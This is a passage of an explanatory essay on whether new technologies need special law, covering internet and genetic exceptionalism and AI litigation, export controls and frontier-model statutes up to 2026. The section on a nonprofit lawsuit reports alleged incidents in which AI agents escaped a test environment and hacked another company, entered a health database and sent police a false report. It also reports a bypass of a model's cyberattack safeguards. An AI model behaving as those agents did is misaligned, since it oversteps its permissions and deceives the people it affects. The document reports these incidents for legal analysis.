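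The FTC also began to treat careless security as an unfair practice, even when a company had made no promises about it. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details from more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power over data security, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2015. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order's requirement of "reasonable" security was too vague to enforce.

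Penalties were weak because the FTC generally could not fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, only for breaking a later order. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2011 without a fine and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. Users bore most of the harm in the meantime, often without knowing it. In June 2018 California passed a general consumer privacy act that gave people rights to see and delete their data, regardless of what a company had promised.

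### When courts adapted well

| Question | Time to a workable rule | Who bore the cost of waiting | Does the result support general law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | 2 years | ProCD | Yes on forming contracts, less on unfair terms |
| Electronic signatures | About 5 years | Firms that kept using paper | Yes, with short statutes |
| Jurisdiction over websites | 13 years or more | People in disputes over where to sue | Yes, against a special test made by judges |
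| Trespass to computers | 7 years | Bidder's Edge and Hamidi | Mostly |
| Sales tax | 26 years | States and local shops | No |
| Privacy | Unfinished after 20 years | Users | Only in part |

Courts applied old rules most successfully when those rules depended on something the internet had not changed, such as whether a person had agreed to a contract or whether a computer still worked. Physical presence had been a fair sign that a company did a lot of business in a state, but online selling made it a poor one.

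Judges also needed to be able to correct mistakes. Trial judges decided *Zippo* and the eBay case, and their rulings do not bind other courts, so later courts could limit or ignore them. The Supreme Court decided *Quill*, so only the Court or Congress could undo it.

Private lawsuits also depend on someone noticing the harm and having enough at stake to sue. ProCD knew who was reselling its listings, but people whose details pass between advertisers usually do not know who is sharing them, and each person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. A public agency can bring such cases if it has adequate penalties.

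Finally, courts are better at deciding whether a rule applies than at designing a system. Sales tax needed common thresholds and forms, and privacy needed routine duties for companies not yet accused of wrongdoing. A legislature can sometimes fill such a gap with a short statute, as with electronic signatures and California's requirement to post a privacy policy, and leave the rest to general law.

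## How scholars in both fields revised the question, 2009 to 2024

By 2009, the legal record was mixed on whether the internet needed its own law, and some legal scholars began to ask which feature of a technology caused which legal problem. Bioethicists revised their question about genetic tests in a similar way.

### Three waves of internet law

*The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism* (2009), by Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, describes three waves in lawmakers' treatment of the internet. In the mid-1990s, some lawmakers hoped the internet would avoid the faults of older media and treated it more favourably. Goldman's main example is Section 230. In the second wave, lawmakers treated online conduct more harshly than the same conduct offline. After a Texas website offered remote-control hunting on a game ranch in 2005, for example, most states banned internet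 hunting but still allowed hunting in person. In the third wave, lawmakers wrote rules for parts of the internet, such as social networks, that differed from the rules for both other websites and offline businesses.

Goldman wanted lawmakers to explain what was different about the internet, and why the difference justified a special rule, before they passed one. The hunting bans would have been hard to justify this way, because if their purpose was to protect animals, they left out nearly all hunting. But requiring lawmakers to give a reason does not settle what counts as a good reason.

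### Calo's essential qualities

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, offered a standard. He identifies a technology's "essential qualities", the features that distinguish it from earlier technologies and from its own components, then looks for the legal disputes they cause. The internet's qualities are connection, collaboration and control. Connection lets people reach each other cheaply at any distance, which led to disputes over where a website's owner could be sued. Control lets whoever runs the software monitor and direct its users, which led to disputes over privacy and digital locks.

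Calo defines a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. Its first essential quality is embodiment. If a word processor crashes and destroys a manuscript, the writer usually cannot recover damages, because courts treat the loss as purely economic. That leniency helped the software industry, but it does not extend to physical injury, which robots can cause. The second quality is emergence, meaning useful behaviour that nobody predicted. Tort liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, which is difficult to decide when a machine is designed to find unexpected solutions.

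The third quality, social valence, is people's tendency to react to robots partly as if they were alive. One American soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. Tort law does not compensate people for injuries they suffer while rescuing their possessions, and Calo asks whether that rule still makes sense when people predictably become attached to a machine.

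Calo calls a technology exceptional only if its widespread use requires systematic changes to law or legal institutions to preserve or rebalance existing values. A few new statutes are not enough, but the technology need not be a separate realm, as Johnson and Post thought cyberspace was. Railways meet his standard because they helped to make negligence the usual basis for tort liability. So does radio, for which Congress created a new commission in the 1920s. Calo expected robots to meet it too. He suggested that criminal law might punish people whose machines unexpectedly caused harm, and that robots might need their own federal agency.

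This standard is stricter than Goldman's, but it requires someone to predict, before the technology is in wide use, how far the law will need to change. Calo acknowledged that his project involved guesswork.

### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied to Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He doubted that lawyers could find a technology's essential qualities apart from how people use it. Crootof and Ard quote his view that a technology's effects are mostly "features of social relations that employ those things". The same model of drone can survey a farmer's own crops or hover over a neighbour's garden, and the two uses raise different legal problems. Balkin therefore advised lawyers to ask which parts of social life a technology makes more important, instead of what is new about it.

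The internet's history supports Balkin. Johnson and Post treated borderlessness as part of the internet's nature, but websites later began filtering visitors by country. Robots may change in a similar way, since the AI systems that most people now use have no body and so lack one of Calo's three qualities. But another of those qualities, social valence, concerns how people respond to machines, not the machines' physical features. Calo and Balkin disagree mainly about whether a list of qualities drawn up early is useful or likely to mislead.

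### Sorting the uncertainty

Crootof and Ard built on Balkin's reply and stopped asking whether a technology is exceptional. In their coursebook, *Technology Law*, they point out that even a new Honda Civic model raises the question of whether last year's speed limit applies to it. It obviously does, but working out why helps explain how law adapts to change.

"Structuring Techlaw" sorts legal uncertainty into three kinds, using a driverless car as the example. Application uncertainty is doubt about whether or how an existing rule applies, such as whether a speed limit written for human drivers covers the car. Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether applying the rule serves its purpose. A limit set because people react slowly may be too strict for a computer, but one set to save fuel still makes sense. Institutional uncertainty is doubt about who should decide. A court can stretch the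 old rule but cannot write a new code, and a road safety agency may know little about robotics.

Crootof and Ard next choose between waiting for evidence of harm and acting in advance. They then choose a response, which may be to extend the old law, write a new one or rethink the whole system. Railways led Congress to rethink the whole system in 1887. It wanted fair shipping rates, doubted that judges could set them case by case, and created a commission to set them.

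Extending an old law requires an analogy, and Crootof and Ard argue that the right analogy depends on the rule. Cars and wagons both have four wheels, which matters for a rule about axles but not for a speed limit. A poor analogy can make a rule useless. A 1930 treaty applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, so a submarine could not legally sink a merchant ship until the ship's crew was safe. Submarines had no room to take the crew on board, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War.

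Crootof has also applied the method to cars that could drive themselves back to the lender after a missed payment. Repossession law aims to protect public safety, so a judge would ordinarily ask whether the car's return trip was safe. The method led her to consider other interests, such as the borrower's chance to deal with a human being before losing the car. She concluded that legislatures should protect these interests in advance, because judges deciding individual claims were poorly placed to weigh them all.

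### Genetic tests in context

In bioethics, Garrison, Brothers, Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar change in *Genomic Contextualism*. They argued that genomic tests resemble other medical tests but combine features in a distinctive way. Under their approach, a doctor or policymaker looks at a particular test in its setting and considers the facts, how people understand them, the values at stake and the possible actions. The usual principles of medical ethics, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding harm, then help decide between the actions.

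Murray, who had coined "genetic exceptionalism", welcomed this approach. He used Jeffrey Botkin's example of a newborn found to have a variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The family link is critical at first, because the mother may have the same variant and be at risk herself. It matters much less to whether an insurer can refuse to pay for the child's breast cancer treatment later in life.

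Murray also had reservations. He found it hard to see what the four headings could leave out, and he thought people should pay attention to context in everything they study, not only genetics. His first objection matters more to legislators than to doctors. A doctor can weigh the context of each test, but a statute has to set one rule for many cases, and contextualism does not establish which differences are large enough to justify a separate rule.

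### Rules for the unfamiliar

Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov explain in *Exceptionalism in Bioethics Debates* why special rules often come before a clear account of what is special. Their main case is a 1972 article on genetic screening by a group at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. Many programmes at the time tested for sickle-cell trait. Most tested preschool children, who gained no direct benefit, and doctors reported that African American adults who took part had faced discrimination at work. The group wanted screening to follow the strict rules for experiments on people instead of those for routine care, because the procedures were untried and could lead to stigma. Its argument did not rely on genetic information being unique.

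On this account, exceptionalism is a temporary barrier around an unfamiliar practice. As people learn more, narrower exceptions for particular tests or situations can replace it. Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov think keeping general exceptionalism after that does more harm than good.

This pattern fits HIV testing, where special consent rules lost much of their justification once treatment improved. It fits genetic statutes less well, since GINA passed 36 years after the Hastings article and Australia banned life insurers from using most genetic results only in 2026. Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain laws that arrived so late. Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov themselves attribute Germany's unusually strict regulation of genetic testing of embryos to the memory of Nazi eugenics.

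### A DNA test sold online

Suppose a company sells a DNA test online for $100. A customer mails in a saliva sample, and a few weeks later the company's website shows her risk of several diseases and a list of other customers who are probably her relatives.

Under Calo's method, the first step is to identify how this product differs from a hospital's genetic test. It differs in two ways: no doctor stands between the laboratory and the customer, and the company can match her with relatives across a large database. The next step is to decide whether either difference calls for systematic legal change. The lack of a doctor probably does not. American medical privacy rules mostly don't cover such companies, but a legislature can fix that with a short amendment.

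The matching is harder to deal with because consent rules generally assume that a person can agree on her own behalf, but her test may expose a brother who never agreed. Requiring relatives to consent would affect contracts, medical research and police investigations. A legislature could instead require the company to keep matching switched off until a customer asks for it and to hide relatives who have not done the same. The test therefore probably falls short of Calo's standard.

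Crootof and Ard's method divides the same product into separate problems.

| Problem | Kind of uncertainty | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The health report is wrong, and it is unclear whether the customer bought a faulty product or a careless service | Application | Extend sales law or negligence law |
| Medical privacy rules leave out the company | Normative | Widen the rules to cover anyone who holds health data |
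| The database exposes relatives who never took a test | Normative | Write a new rule on matching |
| It is unclear who should check the health reports | Institutional | Choose between the drug regulator and the consumer protection agency |

The choice between waiting and acting early can also differ from row to row. Nobody can undo a leak of genetic data, and relatives who never bought a test are badly placed to lobby for a rule, so there is a good case for early limits on storage and matching. A mistaken report that someone is a tenth Norwegian does little harm, so lawmakers can wait for complaints. American regulators acted early on health reports. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe to stop marketing its reports until it had authorisation.

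Calo's method leads to a judgement about the technology as a whole, which would help a legislature decide whether to create a genetic testing agency but would be of little use to a judge hearing a customer's claim about a wrong report. Crootof and Ard's method would help the judge. It could also lead to a special rule on matching and a general rule on health data without any finding that DNA tests are exceptional.

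### What the methods leave undecided

Crootof and Ard acknowledge that their method has "an inescapable element of subjectivity", because people disagree about what a rule is for. In 1916 a Montana court held that a statute on seizing wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas did not cover a car, but a judge who thought the statute's purpose was to stop the liquor could have ruled the other way. The DNA test raises the same difficulty. Leaving the testing company out of medical privacy rules makes sense if the rules exist to protect trust between doctors and patients, but the rules are under-inclusive if they exist to protect health data. Crootof and Ard say lawmakers should state which purpose they have in mind, which makes the disagreement easier to see but does not settle it.

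The method also does not settle which technologies deserve a legislature's attention. Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues (2020) reserve "legal disruption" for technologies that can displace core legal assumptions or distort how a legal system works. Crootof and Ard reject any threshold, since every technology creates some uncertainty. Having no threshold suits courts, which must decide the cases people bring. But a legislature can pass only a limited number of laws, so it needs to rank the problems even if it does not use the word "exceptional".

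These methods also do not determine when a special rule should end. Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov observe that bioethics has no theory of novelty, so nobody can say precisely when an unfamiliar practice has become familiar. Crootof and Ard describe two ways legislatures can avoid the question. They can set an expiry date, as Harriet Hageman proposed for Section 230, or require regular reviews, like those that let people seek exemptions every three years from the American ban on breaking digital copyright locks. By 2021 those reviews had exempted fourteen classes of copyrighted works, but the ban itself remained in force.

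## AI governed by existing law, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute on the safety of AI models. Several states had written their own, but most disputes about AI fell under older laws. Bereaved parents sued under product liability law and authors under copyright law, and the federal government used an export statute to restrict two models.

### A chatbot as a product

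Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, spent months talking to invented characters on the chat app Character.AI. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, in federal court. She argued that the app was defective, that the company had not warned families of its dangers, and that it had broken Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

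Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care. Courts have mostly applied this rule to physical goods. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its characters' messages to users. The company did not rely on Section 230 at this stage.

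In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also declined, for the time being, to treat the characters' output as speech.

Conway's distinction works well for age checks. It is harder to apply to a character's manner, because a company can design a chatbot to sound affectionate, but the affection reaches the user only as words. No jury decided where the line fell, because the two sides told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

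The lawsuits may have changed the product anyway. In November 2025 Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though legislators and regulators were also pressing it by then. Other families have brought suits like Garcia's. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that takes on such cases, lists one against the same companies in Texas. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* describes another, in which the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn.

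These parents knew which app their child had used and had suffered a kind of loss that existing law compensates. Many victims of AI misuse will not be in that position. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn whether an AI model wrote the attack code, or which model did. Product liability also gave Garcia no way to demand changes before her son was harmed.

### Seven million pirated books

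Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in August 2024 for copying their books to train its AI. Anthropic argued that this was fair use. Easterbrook had found the fair use tests too vague even for photocopiers, and Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco had to apply them to a language model.

In June 2025, Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He held that training was fair use, because it used the books for a very different purpose and the authors did not allege that the model had given users copies of their books. Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and he held that this scanning was fair use too. But Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup held that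 this was not fair use and ordered a trial over it.

Copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Alsup also allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of others whose books Anthropic had taken from two of the pirate sites. With about 482,000 eligible books, Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Fixed damages made it worthwhile for authors to sue, as they had for people suing under Illinois's genetic privacy law.

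The authors won a great deal of money for the way Anthropic had obtained the books, but nothing for its training on them. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one second-hand copy of each book and scans it pays only the shop's price and owes the author nothing further. The settlement did not cover most of the seven million files, because they were duplicates or nobody had registered the book in time. Anthropic did not have to withdraw any model, and the authors kept the right to sue over what its models write.

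Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he thought training without permission would often be illegal because AI-written books could crowd out human ones. The legality of training therefore remained uncertain, and piracy looked like a safer claim to bring. In December 2025 a group of writers accused six AI companies of using pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025).

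### A request to stop

In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. The four nonprofits asked the court to prevent harm from AI instead of compensating for it. They relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices of any kind and lets a judge order a company to stop them.

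The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to find out. It also cites an agent that entered an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want the judge to bar the companies they are suing from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into such systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next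 day that no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

The Unfair Competition Law suits this purpose better than product liability does, because it mainly serves to stop conduct and does not provide damages. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for campaigning groups in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association had met the requirement by diverting staff time to respond to an insurer's policy.

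The merits look harder for the nonprofits. Plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes, so the nonprofits can point to laws against hacking, but those laws forbid the break-in and do not cover developing a more capable model. The word "unfair" is broad enough to cover development, but California's appeal courts have used at least three tests for it in consumer cases. The outcome is therefore hard to predict, which was Wilkinson's objection to a general duty of fairness in insurance.

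A judge willing to stop development would also have to decide what "more capable" means, choose a way to measure it and supervise the companies' research for years. California courts may decline such a claim if it would require them to settle complex economic policy. A narrower order, such as one on how companies must contain agents during testing, would probably stand a better chance because it is closer to the incidents the nonprofits describe. Neither order would bind developers outside the case, including those in China.

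State governments can use such laws too. Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-practices law, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state is also asking the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT there a public nuisance.

### Eighteen days in June

The federal government moved much faster than any of these courts. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to voluntarily let officials test their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. A week later, Anthropic released two models built on similar technology. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 to selected partners.

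At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

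The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without any bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its version, but the Commerce Department published no evidence that would have let outsiders test either account.

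On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking for the facts and legal reasoning behind his decision. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to have the directive set aside. Legion had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that more than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released its newest models to a small group of customers first, at the government's request.

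On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

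### Whether a prompt is an export

The department used a general law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under the rules on "deemed exports", a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

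In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible but thought much depended on what the department was trying to control. A narrow reading fits export law better but would have done little about the public's use of Fable.

| What counts as the export | Fit with export law | Who would need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Good | Foreign staff with access to the weights |
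| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Arguable | Foreign users who received them |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

Lutnick's letter took the broadest view. When a user in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

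Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that access may eventually give away some of the technology. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Distillation poses a similar risk, and it is hard to see why the law should treat it more strictly.

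Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither clearly supports the rule. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It does not obviously justify a rule that covers every foreigner, including Canadians in civilian jobs.

The other provision, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that process. The provision also excludes material that sanctions law exempts, such as "informational materials", and Legion argued that this exemption covers Fable and its answers.

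Companies have few ways to contest such a letter. Another section of *Title 50* exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies consult the public before issuing rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. A company is entitled to a hearing before the department fines it, but not before a licence requirement takes effect. Legion therefore argued that the directive exceeded the powers Congress had granted, a claim that does not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act. Because Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, the judge had little left to block, and the case was unlikely to settle whether a prompt is an export.

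### The wrong handle

Garcia's case settled 23 months after her son's death, and the authors' case settled more than four years after Anthropic's first downloads. In both cases, each side could present evidence and the judges published their reasons. Export law allowed a single official to act within hours, before anyone had shown serious harm.

If Sacks was right about Fable, a rule that needed months of public comment would have been useless. Any emergency power has to let officials act before a full hearing. But the need for speed does not explain why the department gave no reasons afterwards. The secrecy also made it harder to answer the suspicion that officials were singling out one company. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic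 surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The directive also shows how a law built for one problem can fit another badly. If it was meant to stop people from using Fable to attack computers, a ban on foreigners was too narrow, because an American criminal could have used the same method. It was also too broad, because it shut out some of the Anthropic engineers best able to repair the safeguards. The rule became a general shutdown only because the company could not separate foreign users from the rest. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws and stayed on sale.

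Even Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, if a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that without broader safety rules, the department might be able to act only through private, one-off orders.

In November 2026 the department published a rule on remote access, but it concerns advanced chips in data centres that serve companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule formally removed the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. A developer can now find out in advance which chips need a licence, but not what would lead the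 department to send it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

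## Statutes for AI and frontier models, 2021 to 2026

While judges and export officials applied older laws to AI, some legislatures wrote new ones. The European Commission proposed the first broad AI statute in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. American states followed, starting in 2024 with an act on automated decisions and later adding laws that cover only frontier models.

### The European AI Act

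The Commission's draft counted software as AI if its makers had used a listed technique (machine learning, logic-based methods, or statistics and search) and it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Commission could change the list without a new statute. If the aim was to control a new kind of software, the list was too broad, because it included the simple statistical formulas that banks have used for decades to score borrowers. The EU dropped the list from the final act, adopted in 2024, which defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

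Most of the draft's duties depended on how a system was used, so the definition mattered less than it might seem. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Companies that supply high-risk systems have to assess the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

This approach did not suit a model that can rank applicants, write poetry and explain chemistry. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the member states and the European Parliament each added rules for general-purpose AI to their versions of the text. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final deal, reached in December 2023, included a separate chapter on these models.

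Under that chapter, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

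The act leaves room for dispute about what a developer must report. It defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers may cause none of these. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must report these within five days and other incidents within two to fifteen days. A developer that signed the code would have to report a serious break-in like this, but one that refused to sign, as Meta did, could argue that the act itself does not require a report.

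The high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 draft, have still not started, although the chapter that lawmakers added late, under pressure from a new product, has taken effect. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

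### Colorado and the California veto

Colorado passed the broadest American AI act in May 2024. It resembled Europe's high-risk rules and covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then, before the act took effect, replaced it with a narrower law based mainly on notices to the people affected.

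California's SB 1047, from the same year, covered only the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also had to be able to shut a model down completely, undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were.

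Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, published in June 2025, which recommended transparency and outside testing.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while the modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. It highlights the shutdown duty, which was in none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Lobbying may explain this pattern as much as any judgement about which rules work.

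### Three states and one template

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047 by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists its required contents, including internal governance, protection of unreleased model weights and incident response plans. Developers must review the framework every year and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. SB 53 also protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and a company that breaks its own framework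 can owe up to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

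Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, only the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin then, and the frameworks and yearly audits follow in January 2028. The legislature sent the bill to the governor in June 2026, and by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois among the three states with enacted laws.

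| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | Above 10^25 operations, or designation | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | None | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Harm the rules aim to prevent | Systemic risk, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
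| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Regulator | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | Office within the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Emergency management agency; attorney general enforces |
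| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the European rules on systemic risk but under none of the state laws. The European rules also cover more kinds of harm. The state laws focus on models that help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful supervision, or escape control. CSIS notes that the European rules add large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

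The California, New York and Illinois laws share definitions and thresholds. The law firm thinks they have in effect set a national standard, because no developer will build a separate model for Illinois. Where the laws differ, a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. For example, California allows 15 days to report an incident, but New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, so a company will report within 72 hours. The common complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork has more force outside frontier safety, where states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many other subjects.

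Outside audits are the main point of disagreement. Legislators removed audit requirements from early versions of both the RAISE Act and SB 53. California now requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois requires developers to use an independent auditor with no conflicts of interest and to publish a report of the audit. Until 2028, the public will mostly depend on each company's own account of whether it has followed its framework.

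### The first year of SB 53

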